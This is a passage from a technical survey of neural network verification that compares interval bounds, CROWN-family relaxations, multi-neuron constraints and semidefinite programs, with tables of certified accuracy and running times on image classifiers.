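Propagation tightness τ, the exact width divided by the interval width, shows how interval training affects the weights. Mao and colleagues prove that a network of two linear layers has τ = 1 on every box only if, for each input and output, the weight products along all paths between them have the same sign. The two-neuron network fails this condition because the two paths from x₂ to y have weight products of 1 and −1.

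Under this condition, if no weight is zero, choosing 2d − 1 of the signs in a d × d product matrix determines the rest. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 signs out of 100. Random weights are far from satisfying the condition. At initialisation, τ is proportional to one over the square root of the width, and two linear layers with 500 neurons between them have τ ≈ 0.056, so interval bounds are about 18 times too wide. The value of τ also shrinks exponentially with depth.

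Training can make interval bounds tighter. Mao and colleagues trained small networks on colour images at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. With interval training, the tightness τ rose with the radius, reaching 0.98, whereas PGD training hardly changed it. At radii of 0.005 and below, the restriction that interval training places on the weights did more harm than good, and even certified accuracy fell. At 0.01 and above, interval training gave higher certified accuracy than the alternatives.

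Their comparison of five training methods on a four-layer convolutional network shows the drawback. COLT is a certified training method that uses no interval bounds, IBP-R adds them as a weak penalty, and SABR computes them only for a small box around an adversarial example. The accuracies are percentages, and those for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Training | τ (2/255) | Accuracy | Certified | τ (8/255) | Accuracy | Certified |
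|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | not given | 0.007 | 69.3 | not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| Interval | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

Accuracy on unperturbed images falls at every step down the table as τ rises. At the smaller radius, it is 18 points lower with interval training than with PGD. For comparing verifiers, τ matters most. Interval bounds are about a thousand times too wide on the PGD network at 2/255 but only a quarter too wide on the interval-trained one, so a tighter method has far more room to improve on them on the PGD network.

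SABR's box has radius λε, and Mao and colleagues found that τ depends more on this radius than on ε. Shrinking λ from 1 improved both ordinary and certified accuracy until λ reached about 0.4 and τ fell below 0.5.

### Mixtures of adversarial and interval training

Current methods exploit this by training on a mixture. MTL-IBP uses the loss

a × (interval loss) + (1 − a) × (adversarial loss).

MTL-IBP is interval training when a = 1 and adversarial training when a = 0, so it covers a range of networks. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* uses networks trained with MTL-IBP.

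Each published network from these methods represents one point in that range, often chosen for no stated reason. CTBench, a 2025 benchmark, tuned each certified training method with a grid search of up to 250 evaluations to make the comparison fair. This careful tuning gave stronger guarantees than the original papers had reported. But CTBench tuned for certified accuracy, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) shows that on some benchmarks this greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

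One study proposes comparing training methods by their Pareto fronts. A front contains the settings at which ordinary accuracy can't improve without lowering certified accuracy, and vice versa. The study ran 300 trials per benchmark for each of four methods (interval training, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP) on a seven-layer convolutional network. Bounds that are quick to compute guided the search, and α,β-CROWN then certified the networks on the front, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

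Nearly all earlier results fell behind these fronts. On colour images at ε = 2/255, SABR gave the best ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP, by a small margin, the best certified accuracy. At 8/255 all four methods contributed to the joint front, with modest differences between them, and plain interval training was competitive at higher ordinary accuracy. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP, from 2019, had almost 6 points more ordinary accuracy than in its best published result, which suggests that earlier papers had compared new methods with badly tuned old ones.

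All of these accuracies are inflated, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's habit of tuning on the test images. When they tuned on separate validation images instead, the fronts were strictly worse in every case. The inflation shouldn't favour one verifier over another.

In their experiments, cutting α,β-CROWN's time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 left the colour-image fronts unchanged and reduced the total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. Apparently, the extra time resolved few additional images on these networks. A benchmark built only from such networks would therefore be a poor test of what a slower, tighter verifier can add.

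On PGD-trained networks, the gap between the robustness seen under attack and the robustness verifiers can certify is much larger. One convolutional digit classifier in Jovanović and colleagues' study withstood a PGD attack on 91% of images at ε = 0.3, but the best of their five relaxations certified only 11.9%. Salman and colleagues' measurements also vary a great deal with the training method.

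### Architectures that build in a ranking

The design of a network can have the same effect as the loss. Some designers limit how far each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, which keeps the network's Lipschitz constant small, so its output changes slowly as the input changes. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a bound that certified far more images than α-CROWN on the 65,000-neuron classifier, but this bound works only where the product is small compared with the margins.

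A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself make interval bounds tight. A rotation by 45 degrees preserves every Euclidean distance, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. But its outputs are (x₁ ± x₂)/√2, and interval arithmetic widens both ranges by a factor of √2. After ten such rotations, the interval bounds are 32 times as wide as the input box, although the true ranges can't be more than √2 times as wide. Mao and colleagues prove a related result for maps that compress high-dimensional data to k numbers and expand it again without stretching any distance. For k = 100, interval bounds grow by a factor of about 64 and the exact ranges by about 8.

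Mixed-monotone networks favour intervals instead. In October 2026, Fingerhut and colleagues built networks of the form f = g − h, where g and h are subnetworks with no negative weights and with activations that never decrease. Both can only rise as the inputs rise, so over a box with lowest corner p and highest corner q,

g(p) − h(q) ≤ f(x) ≤ g(q) − h(p).

Computing this enclosure takes two evaluations of the network. Interval propagation returns the same bounds, because when no weight is negative it amounts to evaluating each layer at its lowest and highest inputs.

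The enclosure can still be loose because it combines the extremes of g and h even when they occur at different inputs. For example, the function 1 − |x − 1| has range [0, 1] on [0, 2], but its enclosure is [−2, 2] when it is written as x minus 2 max(x − 1, 0), and [−1, 1] when it is written as min(x, 1) minus max(x − 1, 0). Training can therefore tighten the enclosure by finding a better split of the same function.

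Fingerhut and colleagues trained such networks to fit a wavy function of one input and compared verifiers on boxes of radius 0.05. The table gives the width of each method's bounds divided by the width of the sampled output range, averaged over five seeds.

| Layers | Interval (same as the two-evaluation enclosure) | Zonotope | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
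| 3 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.004 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

Intervals give the loosest bounds at two layers but tighter bounds than zonotopes and CROWN at eight. α-CROWN is nearly exact at every depth, but at eight layers it took 4.3 seconds per box, about 20,600 times as long as the two evaluations. The training loss for these networks did not penalize the width of the bounds, so the reversal comes from the architecture and depth. In a separate test on three-layer networks, even a small penalty cut the ratio for intervals from 1.82 to 1.02 with no loss of accuracy. A penalty 100 times larger cut it to 1.000 but made the predictions noticeably worse.

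These are tiny regression networks, and the results don't show that the pattern would carry over to image classifiers. The sign constraint matters more than the monotonicity. The researchers also tried subnetworks that are monotone because each adds a multiple of the sum of its inputs to a function with a small Lipschitz constant. The added terms cancel in g − h but not in the enclosure, which was 19.4 times too wide with two inputs and a radius of 0.5, compared with 1.045 times for the sign-constrained version.

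### Choosing the test networks

A fair test of verifiers needs networks trained by several methods. A reasonable minimum is one network each from standard training, PGD training, training on a linear relaxation, and either interval training or a mixture such as MTL-IBP. The networks should share an architecture and a dataset. Otherwise a difference between two networks could come from depth or width, as it may have for Raghunathan and colleagues' PGD network.

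The results for each network belong in separate rows, because an average over networks mostly reflects how many of each kind the experimenter included. In Jovanović and colleagues' cross-comparison, CROWN certifies an average of 39.9% of images over the six networks and intervals certify 35.1%. Without the DeepZ-trained network, the averages are 35.1% for CROWN and 42.1% for intervals.

"Trained with MTL-IBP" is too vague a description, because the mixing weight a can put the network almost anywhere between PGD and interval training. A paper should state this weight, the training radius and any extra scaling of that radius, which Kaulen and colleagues found influential on many of their benchmarks. τ and the share of unstable neurons are also easy to report, and readers can use them to judge how well a network suits intervals or linear relaxations before looking at any verifier's score.

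Comparing verifiers at a second, smaller radius is worth the extra runs. On the interval-trained convolutional digit classifier, the five relaxations certified between 12.4% and 86.8% of images at ε = 0.3. On the version for ε = 0.1, all five certified between 92.3% and 94.7%, so the choice of verifier hardly mattered at that radius.

Developers of a new relaxation should be especially careful when they test it on networks trained with that same relaxation. These networks are legitimate test cases, since a user may well train and certify a network with the same verifier. But the results measure how well the training and the verifier work together. A claim that the relaxation is tighter than its rivals requires tests on networks trained without any verifier's bounds.

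## Measured gains from interval bounds to the best linear relaxation

Tighter linear methods can improve most on interval arithmetic when the network was trained without any verifier's bounds. Salman and colleagues measured how tight such methods can get by solving the triangle linear program to its optimum on dozens of networks. Without branching, no method that relaxes each ReLU separately, using only that ReLU's input, can give a tighter bound, so zonotopes, CROWN and α-CROWN cannot do better than their results.

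### The optimal linear program on 1,000 machines

The experiment compared three procedures. LP-GREEDY is the Wong–Kolter method, which needs no solver. LP-LAST takes its intermediate bounds from LP-GREEDY and solves linear programs only for the final margins. LP-ALL solves two linear programs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, before it bounds the margins.

LP-ALL requires so much computation that the researchers ran it on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, each with two virtual CPUs and 7 gigabytes of memory. The study ran about 100 million jobs and used more than 22 CPU-years, or roughly 7 CPU-seconds per job. The linear programs for deeper layers take longer to solve because they cover more preceding layers.

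The table gives upper bounds on the robust error, which is the percentage of handwritten-digit test images that the network misclassifies for at least one input in the box. The PGD attack gives a lower bound. The exact solver had an hour per problem and often ran out of time. In those cases the table shows the range it established.

| Training | Hidden layers | ε | PGD attack | Exact solver | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
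|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 × 100 | 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16–13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Standard | 2 × 100 | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43–48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Standard | 2 × 100 | 0.05 | 53.37 | 53.37–94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 |
| PGD | 2 × 100 | 0.03 | 4.17 | 4.18–5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| PGD | 2 × 100 | 0.05 | 6.06 | 6.11–11.38 | 23.29 | 33.09 |
| PGD | 2 × 100 | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
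| PGD | 1 × 500 | 0.1 | 11.51 | 14.36–30.81 | 60.14 | 67.50 |
| Wong–Kolter bounds | 2 × 100 | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| Wong–Kolter bounds | 2 × 100 | 0.2 | 33.85 | 36.33 | 37.50 | 41.67 |
| Wong–Kolter bounds | 2 × 100 | 0.3 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |
| Wong–Kolter bounds | 2 × 100 | 0.4 | 81.85 | 83.17 | 83.62 | 87.89 |

On the PGD-trained network with two hidden layers, at ε = 0.1, LP-ALL certified 9.75 percentage points more of the test images than LP-GREEDY. The exact solver certified another 27 points, even though it often timed out. More than a quarter of the test images are therefore robust, but no method that relaxes ReLUs one at a time can certify them. On the standard and PGD-trained networks, LP-ALL never closed more than 45% of the gap between LP-GREEDY and the exact error.

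In the PGD-trained network with one hidden layer, the intermediate bounds are exact, as they always are for a first hidden layer, so they cannot cause any looseness. LP-ALL still left 60.14% of the images uncertified, while the exact solver left at most 30.81%. The whole difference of at least 29 points comes from relaxing the ReLUs separately. A better solver for the relaxed problem would not help, since LP-ALL had already found its optimum.

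The networks trained on Wong–Kolter bounds have much smaller gaps, as expected when training rewards a tight bound. At ε = 0.3 and 0.4, LP-ALL is within half a percentage point of the exact error, but those two networks misclassify 39% and 68% of the unperturbed images. Salman and colleagues accept that the barrier need not limit certified training, which can look for networks on which a loose relaxation is accurate.

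### Certified radii

The second test measured the largest radius each procedure could certify, using ten images per network. PGD gave an upper limit, the smallest radius at which it found a misclassified input. The table shows mean radii for some of the digit classifiers, in thousandths of the pixel range. The last column is the PGD radius divided by the LP-ALL radius.

| Network | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | PGD | Ratio |
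|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100 | Standard | 14.2 | 15.1 | 15.8 | 28.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 × 100 | PGD | 41.7 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 81.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 × 100 | Wong–Kolter bounds | 81.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 118.1 | 1.4 |
| 9 × 100 | Standard | 11.4 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 31.4 | 2.2 |
| 9 × 100 | PGD | 19.4 | 21.1 | 25.4 | 94.6 | 3.7 |
| 9 × 100 | Wong–Kolter bounds | 68.3 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 103.9 | 1.4 |
| 9 × 500 | PGD | 20.8 | 22.0 | 28.5 | 129.5 | 4.5 |
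| Four convolutional layers | Standard | 6.1 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 43.3 | 4.9 |

Across all the digit networks with standard or PGD training, LP-ALL's radius was typically 1.5 to 5 times smaller than PGD's. LP-GREEDY's radius was up to about 7.1 times smaller.

Solving only the final program (LP-LAST) raised the mean radius by 5% to 12% over LP-GREEDY, and solving every program (LP-ALL) raised it by 5% to 43%. Most of the larger gains came from the intermediate bounds, and these gains grew with depth. On the PGD-trained networks in the table, LP-ALL did no better than LP-LAST with two hidden layers but 20% to 30% better with nine. The gap to PGD was still widest on the deep networks.

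Training on Wong–Kolter bounds had a less consistent effect on colour images. On these images, LP-ALL's median radius was 32% to 43% below PGD's for networks trained this way and 25% to 43% below it for PGD-trained networks. The gaps may have remained large because training did not tighten the bounds at the certified radii, which were 1.5 to 2.8 times the training radius of 8/255. Untrained networks with random weights also had large gaps, so training is not the cause.

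The radius test uses only ten images, and its 5% search tolerance is about the size of the smallest gains. It also has no exact radius for comparison, so part of each gap may come from PGD missing a closer adversarial input. The error test covers only networks with at most 500 hidden neurons, and its one-hour limit matters most for the standard network at ε = 0.05. The true error there could be anywhere from 53% to 94%, so LP-ALL's 98% may be nearly exact or very loose. The evidence for the barrier is strongest in the rows where the solver's upper bound on the error is far below LP-ALL's.

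### From intervals to CROWN and α-CROWN

Zhao and colleagues measured the steps that take less computation on 85 competition problems about digit classifiers with layers of 256 neurons. They computed intermediate bounds in five ways and gave each set to the same mixed-integer solver, with a total limit of 20 minutes per problem. The last two rows of the table show results for their own mixed-integer method, first with its window of the last few layers and then with all preceding layers.

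| Source of intermediate bounds | Mean interval width | Unstable neurons | Linear program's bound | Seconds to compute bounds | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 2,028 | 634 | −25,232 | 3.5 | 37 |
| CROWN | 96 | 302 | −1,169 | 3.5 | 62 |
| α-CROWN | 54 | 269 | −578 | 4.9 | 61 |
| Mixed-integer, last few layers | 12.4 | 102 | −24.8 | 90 | 80 |
| Mixed-integer, all preceding layers | 12.9 | 102 | −0.6 | 121 | 79 |

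Moving from intervals to CROWN gave the largest gain, narrowing the intervals by a factor of 21 and halving the number of unstable neurons with no measurable increase in time. Both took 3.5 seconds, which suggests that most of the time went on starting the software. α-CROWN took 1.4 seconds more and nearly halved the width again, but it stabilised only 32 more neurons. The solver also settled one problem fewer, a difference that could easily come from the time limit.

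Every bound in the fourth column comes from the triangle linear program, so the improvement from −25,232 to −578 comes entirely from the intermediate bounds. The averages are of raw scores, so a few hard problems can dominate them, which may be why the shorter window has narrower intervals but a lower average bound.

The mixed-integer rows go beyond linear relaxation, and their intervals are about four times narrower than α-CROWN's. The comparison doesn't include a linear program that solves for its own intermediate bounds, so it's unclear how much of this improvement a purely linear method could have achieved.

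Window length also mattered on the one problem where Zhao and colleagues varied it. A window of two layers stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, whereas a window of three stabilised almost as many as the full network did. Their method settled this problem within five minutes, which no complete verifier in the competition had managed.

### Gradient steps in place of a linear programming solver

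α-CROWN can equal the linear program when the intermediate bounds are fixed, and the practical question is how much time it saves. Wang and colleagues compared branch-and-bound verifiers on three colour-image classifiers, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. The table gives the mean time, the mean number of cases examined and the share of properties that timed out.

| Bounding method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
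|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 2,368 s, 1,021 cases, 36% | 2,871 s, 813 cases, 49% | 2,751 s, 401 cases, 39% |
| α-CROWN | 695 s, 119,523 cases, 17% | 496 s, 80,520 cases, 9% | 106 s, 2,455 cases, 1% |
| β-CROWN | 226 s, 509,609 cases, 6% | 118 s, 217,691 cases, 3% | 6 s, 205 cases, 0% |

On the base network, the linear programming verifier examined one case every 2.3 seconds, α-CROWN about 170 per second and β-CROWN about 2,250 per second. The linear programs ran on CPUs and the other two methods on GPUs, so the comparison also reflects a difference in hardware, but a user would face the same difference.

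α-CROWN handles the cases from branching imperfectly because it ignores some of the information in a split. β-CROWN adds each split condition to the bound with its own multiplier β, which it tunes along with the slopes. Take the two-neuron network and the case z₁ ≤ 0, where r₁ is 0 and y equals r₂. CROWN maximises the upper line 0.55z₂ + 0.99 over the whole square and returns 2.2. It reaches that value at the input (1, −1), where z₁ is 0.2, so the input doesn't belong to this case. Subtracting βz₁ can only raise the expression when z₁ ≤ 0, so it keeps the bound sound:

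y ≤ 0.55z₂ + 0.99 − βz₁ ≤ 2.2 − 0.2β, for β from 0 to 0.55.

At β = 0.55 this gives 2.09, the same value that a linear program gives with the original intermediate bounds. The true maximum is 2, at (0.8, −1). β-CROWN can reach this maximum by recomputing the range of z₂ for this case, which narrows it from [−1.8, 2.2] to [−1.6, 2].

This second gain probably explains the results on the deep network. The linear programming verifier and β-CROWN used the same rule for choosing which neuron to split. β-CROWN settled all 100 properties after an average of 205 cases, while the linear programming verifier averaged 401 cases and left 39 properties unsettled. With fixed intermediate bounds, β-CROWN could at best have matched the linear program, so its advantage per case must have come from better intermediate bounds. Linear programming verifiers usually compute those bounds once, with a fast method.

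### Activations other than ReLU

For a ReLU, any lower slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound line through the origin, which makes tuning easy. Smooth activations such as GELU, which the language models GPT and BERT use, have no such fixed family of lines. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, propose a general method called SLiR. For an activation f and any slope m, it sets the upper line to mz + b, with

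b = the maximum of f(z) − mz for z between l and u.

The lower line uses the minimum. Every slope gives a sound line, so gradient steps can search over slopes freely. The maximum lies either at an endpoint or where the derivative of f equals m, and for sigmoid and tanh a formula gives those points. For functions without such a formula, SLiR encloses f once between two piecewise linear functions and then optimises over those. This optimisation is fast enough to repeat at every gradient step.

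Some slopes give sound but useless bounds. For a ReLU with u = 2.2, a lower slope of 1.5 gives the line 1.5z − 1.1, which is a looser lower bound than r ≥ z for every z below 2.2. SLiR avoids such slopes by restricting each slope to the range found on the convex hull of the function's graph. That range can be narrow and differs between neurons.

The researchers compared SLiR with α-CROWN on 100 images per network, with 20 gradient steps for each lower and each upper bound. The table gives the number of images certified before and after tuning. The last column gives the number of images on which a PGD attack failed, where the paper reports that number.

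| Network | α-CROWN before | α-CROWN after | SLiR before | SLiR after | Not broken by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, sigmoid | 27 | 33 | 29 | 33 | |
| Digits, tanh | 10 | 20 | 16 | 21 | |
| Digits, GELU | 64 | 70 | 72 | 75 | 92 |
| Digits, Swish | 34 | 47 | 76 | 76 | 86 |
| Digits, Mish | 0 | 6 | 63 | 66 | 92 |
| Digits, LiSHT | 0 | 9 | 81 | 86 | 95 |
| Colour images, GELU | 11 | 14 | 20 | 21 | 60 |
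| Colour images, Swish | 2 | 5 | 23 | 23 | 61 |

α-CROWN has hand-made relaxations for sigmoid, tanh and GELU, and there the two methods are close. For Mish it has to build the function out of simpler ones and relax each of them, which makes the network effectively deeper. Kern and colleagues report that SLiR verifies up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier tools, but that figure comes from the LiSHT digit network, where the best earlier tool certified 11 images and SLiR certified 86. On the colour-image LiSHT network, no tool certified any.

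On the Swish, Mish and LiSHT digit networks, a good initial linear bound helped more than tuning. SLiR verified more images before tuning than α-CROWN did after tuning, and took less time. Tuning SLiR verified at most five more images. On the colour images, a large gap remains after tuning between the number of images verified and the number that survive the attack, and better slopes alone seem unlikely to close it.

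### Running times in 2026 comparisons

Tuning can add far more running time on a CPU than it did in Zhao and colleagues' GPU test. On four CPU cores, α-CROWN took 16 seconds to bound all 100 images for the sigmoid network without tuning and 3,185 seconds with it. This 195-fold increase in time let it certify six more images. On the GELU digit network, tuning increased the time 520-fold, also for six more images. SLiR took longer than α-CROWN on both networks, and its tuned run on the GELU network took 5,794 seconds.

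A verifier can avoid most of this computation by stopping as soon as the bound is good enough. Le and colleagues did this with a decoder that reconstructs images from a radio signal. They checked whether the worst reconstruction error stays below each of seven thresholds, in 700 instances on one GPU. Interval arithmetic certified none of them. DeepPoly and α-CROWN certified the same 211, in about 0.10 and 0.11 seconds per query. α-CROWN certified all 211 in its first pass, which does the same work as DeepPoly, so these times don't measure how long tuning takes.

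In Le and colleagues' test, the description of the input set made a larger difference than the choice between DeepPoly and α-CROWN. The radio channel rotates all the received symbols by the same unknown angle. The verifiers certified 19 instances when each symbol had its own interval, which ignores the fact that the rotation is shared. They certified 192 after the researchers made the shared rotation an input to the network, described by two numbers.

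## Measured gains from multi-neuron and semidefinite relaxations

On a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the triangle linear program certified 20.1% of 1,000 test images at ε = 0.026, while 84.2% survived a PGD attack. Choosing better slopes for the linear bounds can't close that gap, because the program already gives the best bound possible when each ReLU is relaxed separately. Multi-neuron and semidefinite methods add constraints missing from the triangle relaxation. Another approach keeps the bounds that take less compute and splits the problem into cases.

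### Joint constraints on 1,000 images per network

kPoly, the verifier built on the k-ReLU framework, divides each layer into sets of at most five neurons and computes exact hulls for groups of up to three within each set. PRIMA approximates the hulls in polynomial time, so it can draw its groups from much larger sets. Tang and colleagues credit most of its advantage in precision to those larger sets.

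The two verifiers from Tjandraatmadja and colleagues relax one ReLU at a time over all its inputs, and add an inequality only where the current solution violates it. FastC2V starts from DeepPoly's lines and runs the usual backward substitution. It then takes the input that gives the worst bound and runs forward from it to compute each neuron's value in the relaxation. If a neuron's value violates one of the new inequalities, that inequality replaces the neuron's upper line. OptC2V adds the violated inequalities to the triangle linear program and solves it again, and it does this three times in the experiments.

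On the two-neuron network, DeepPoly's upper bound of 1.1x₁ + 2.2 reaches its maximum of 3.3 at every point on the side x₁ = 1. If FastC2V picks the point (1, 0), the triangle lines allow each neuron to output 1.65 there, but the new inequalities allow only 1.2, and replacing both lines gives the exact maximum of 2.4. If it picks the corner (1, 1), only the second neuron violates its inequality. The new bound is then 2.2 + 0.65x₁ − 0.45x₂, which still reaches 3.3 at (1, −1), so getting to 2.4 takes another round. The experiments ran FastC2V for only one round, so more rounds may give tighter bounds than those reported.

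The first table gives the percentage of the 1,000 images that each method certified, and its last column gives the percentage that the network still classified correctly under a PGD attack. The second table gives the mean seconds per image. The linear program and FastC2V figures come from Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, and the rest come from Wang and colleagues, who copied many of the older results.

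| Network | DeepPoly | Linear program | FastC2V | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | β-CROWN with branching | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 × 100 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 27.9 | 44.1 | 42.9 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| Digits, 8 × 100 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 26.9 | 36.9 | 38.4 | 42.8 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Digits, 5 × 200 | 29.2 | 34.4 | 47.7 | 57.4 | 60.1 | 69.0 | 77.4 | 90.1 |
| Digits, 8 × 200 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 39.2 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 62.4 | 73.5 | 91.1 |
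| Digits, small convolutional | 15.8 | 24.2 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 43.6 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 71.1 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 73.6 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| Colour, small convolutional | 35.9 | 37.3 | 39.0 | 39.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 46.3 | 48.1 |
| Colour, large convolutional | 42.1 | | | 45.9 | | 48.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| Colour, residual | 24.1 | | | 24.5 | | 24.8 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

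| Network | DeepPoly | Linear program | FastC2V | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | β-CROWN with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 × 100 | 0.7 | 51 | 8.7 | 307 | 137 | 159 | 102 |
| Digits, 8 × 100 | 1.4 | 386 | 19 | 171 | 759 | 301 | 103 |
| Digits, 5 × 200 | 2.4 | 218 | 25 | 187 | 403 | 224 | 86 |
| Digits, 8 × 200 | 5.6 | 2,825 | 57 | 464 | 3,451 | 395 | 95 |
| Digits, small convolutional | 3 | 23 | 5.3 | 477 | 55 | 42 | 7.0 |
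| Digits, large convolutional | 21 | 25 | 16 | 40 | 102 | 11 | 3.1 |
| Colour, small convolutional | 4 | 38 | 15 | 86 | 105 | 13 | 6.8 |
| Colour, large convolutional | 43 | | | 346 | | 176 | 15 |
| Colour, residual | 1 | | | 91 | | 1.7 | 1.6 |

PRIMA certified at least twice as many images as the linear program on the two networks with five hidden layers and on the small convolutional digit classifier. FastC2V also beat the linear program on six of the seven networks where both ran. The exception was the large convolutional digit classifier, which was trained with DiffAI for tight bounds. FastC2V also seems to do worse than DeepPoly on that network, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' own DeepPoly run certified only 65.2% of images there, so FastC2V did improve on its baseline. On the network with eight layers of 200 neurons, FastC2V took 57 seconds per image, compared with 47 minutes for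 the linear program.

The residual network is not useful for comparing these methods because DeepPoly was already within 0.7 points of the PGD limit, so even a perfect verifier would have scored only slightly higher.

### Branching overtakes the joint constraints

β-CROWN certified the most images on every network, or tied for the most, although each of its cases uses a single-neuron relaxation. On the fully connected networks its lead over PRIMA was 8 to 19 points, but those runs also spent time on mixed-integer programs for some of the intermediate bounds. The small convolutional digit classifier is a cleaner comparison. β-CROWN certified 72.7% in 7 seconds per image there, half a point below the PGD limit, and PRIMA certified 59.8% in 42 seconds.

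Tang and colleagues found the opposite order in 2023 with FaGMR, their tool that picks groups by estimated volume. On average, it verified 46.7% more problems than α,β-CROWN in 43.1% less time. It also verified at least as many problems as PRIMA in 11.2% less time, because it skips many groups whose constraints already follow from those of other groups. The time saving over PRIMA is plausible, but the lead over α,β-CROWN is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' results. An average of percentage gains can depend heavily on a network where α,β-CROWN verified few problems, and α,β-CROWN's results depend on its branching settings and time limit.

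The 2020 and 2021 results are now mostly of historical interest, because developers have since moved joint constraints inside branch and bound as cutting planes. A cutting plane is an inequality that every real output satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. In the two-neuron network,

r₁ + r₂ ≤ 0.55(z₁ + z₂) + 1.08

is one. A verifier can add it to the backward pass with an adjustable multiplier γ, just as β-CROWN adds a split. For γ between 0 and 1 the result is

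y ≤ 3.3 − 0.9γ.

Gradient steps on γ alone therefore take the bound from the single-neuron barrier to the exact 2.4, without a linear programming solver.

GCP-CROWN (2022) and BICCOS (2024) extend β-CROWN in this way, using a mixed-integer solver to find the cuts. Chiu and colleagues tested them in 2025 against Euclidean (ℓ2) perturbations. On a small fully connected digit classifier, GCP-CROWN certified 41% of 200 images, BICCOS 38% and β-CROWN 36%. On the eight larger networks, the cuts added at most 3.5 percentage points. These results probably understate the gains from cutting planes on box perturbations. The same group left GCP-CROWN out of its 2026 tests, saying that GCP-CROWN's procedure can't generate proper cuts for ℓ2 perturbations.

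### Semidefinite programs on image classifiers

The interior-point SDP certified far more images than the triangle program on one of Raghunathan and colleagues' networks with 500 hidden neurons, but took 25 minutes per image. SDP-FO aimed to run the same kind of relaxation on larger networks, using a first-order solver on a GPU. Wang and colleagues compared it with three other methods on 200 images per network, at ε = 0.3 for digits and 2/255 for colour images. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with seconds per image in brackets.

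| Network | CROWN | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN with branching | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0 (0.1) | 43.4 (over 20 hours) | 44.5 (136) | 70.5 (21) | 76.5 |
| Colour, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 (0.5) | 32.8 (over 25 hours) | 38.0 (344) | 46.5 (32) | 65.0 |
| Colour, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5 (0.9) | 46.0 (over 25 hours) | 53.5 (44) | 54.0 (12) | 63.5 |
| Colour, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5 (0.6) | 39.6 (over 25 hours) | 41.5 (4.8) | 44.0 (5.8) | 50.0 |
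| Colour, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5 (0.7) | 40.0 (over 25 hours) | 45.0 (4.9) | 46.0 (5.6) | 49.5 |
| Colour, CNN-A-Mix | 23.5 (0.4) | 39.6 (over 25 hours) | 37.5 (34) | 41.5 (50) | 53.0 |
| Colour, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0 (0.5) | 47.8 (over 25 hours) | 48.5 (7.0) | 50.5 (5.9) | 57.5 |

β-CROWN certified 2 to 27 points more than SDP-FO. Wang and colleagues also compared the bounds themselves, on 100 random images for each of two of the networks, using the margin against the runner-up class. β-CROWN's bound was tighter on all of them, after 3 minutes per image compared with an average of 178 for SDP-FO. This is good evidence against SDP-FO as a tool. It is weaker evidence against the relaxation, since SDP-FO sometimes fails to converge and then returns a looser bound than the SDP's optimum.

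Layer-wise SDPs use one smaller matrix per pair of adjacent layers, which makes an accurate interior-point solver practical. Boyer and colleagues timed two of them in July 2026, along with their own program that handles all rival classes at once. One of the two layer-wise SDPs adds product cuts, which come from multiplying pairs of known inequalities. For example, r₁ ≥ 0 and u − r₂ ≥ 0 give ur₁ − r₁r₂ ≥ 0, which is linear in the entries of the matrix. The table gives the number of images certified out of those correctly classified, and the mean time per image on a 64-core CPU.

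| Network | ε | Layer-wise SDP | With 10% of product cuts | All classes in one program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 9 × 100 | 0.026 | 41 of 96, 559 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s | 25 of 96, 5,896 s |
| Digits, 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 56 of 100, 906 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s | 71 of 100, 5,054 s |
| Colour images, 100 classes | 0.001 | 72,136 s (one image) | 92,776 s (one image) | 121 of 139, 2,091 s |

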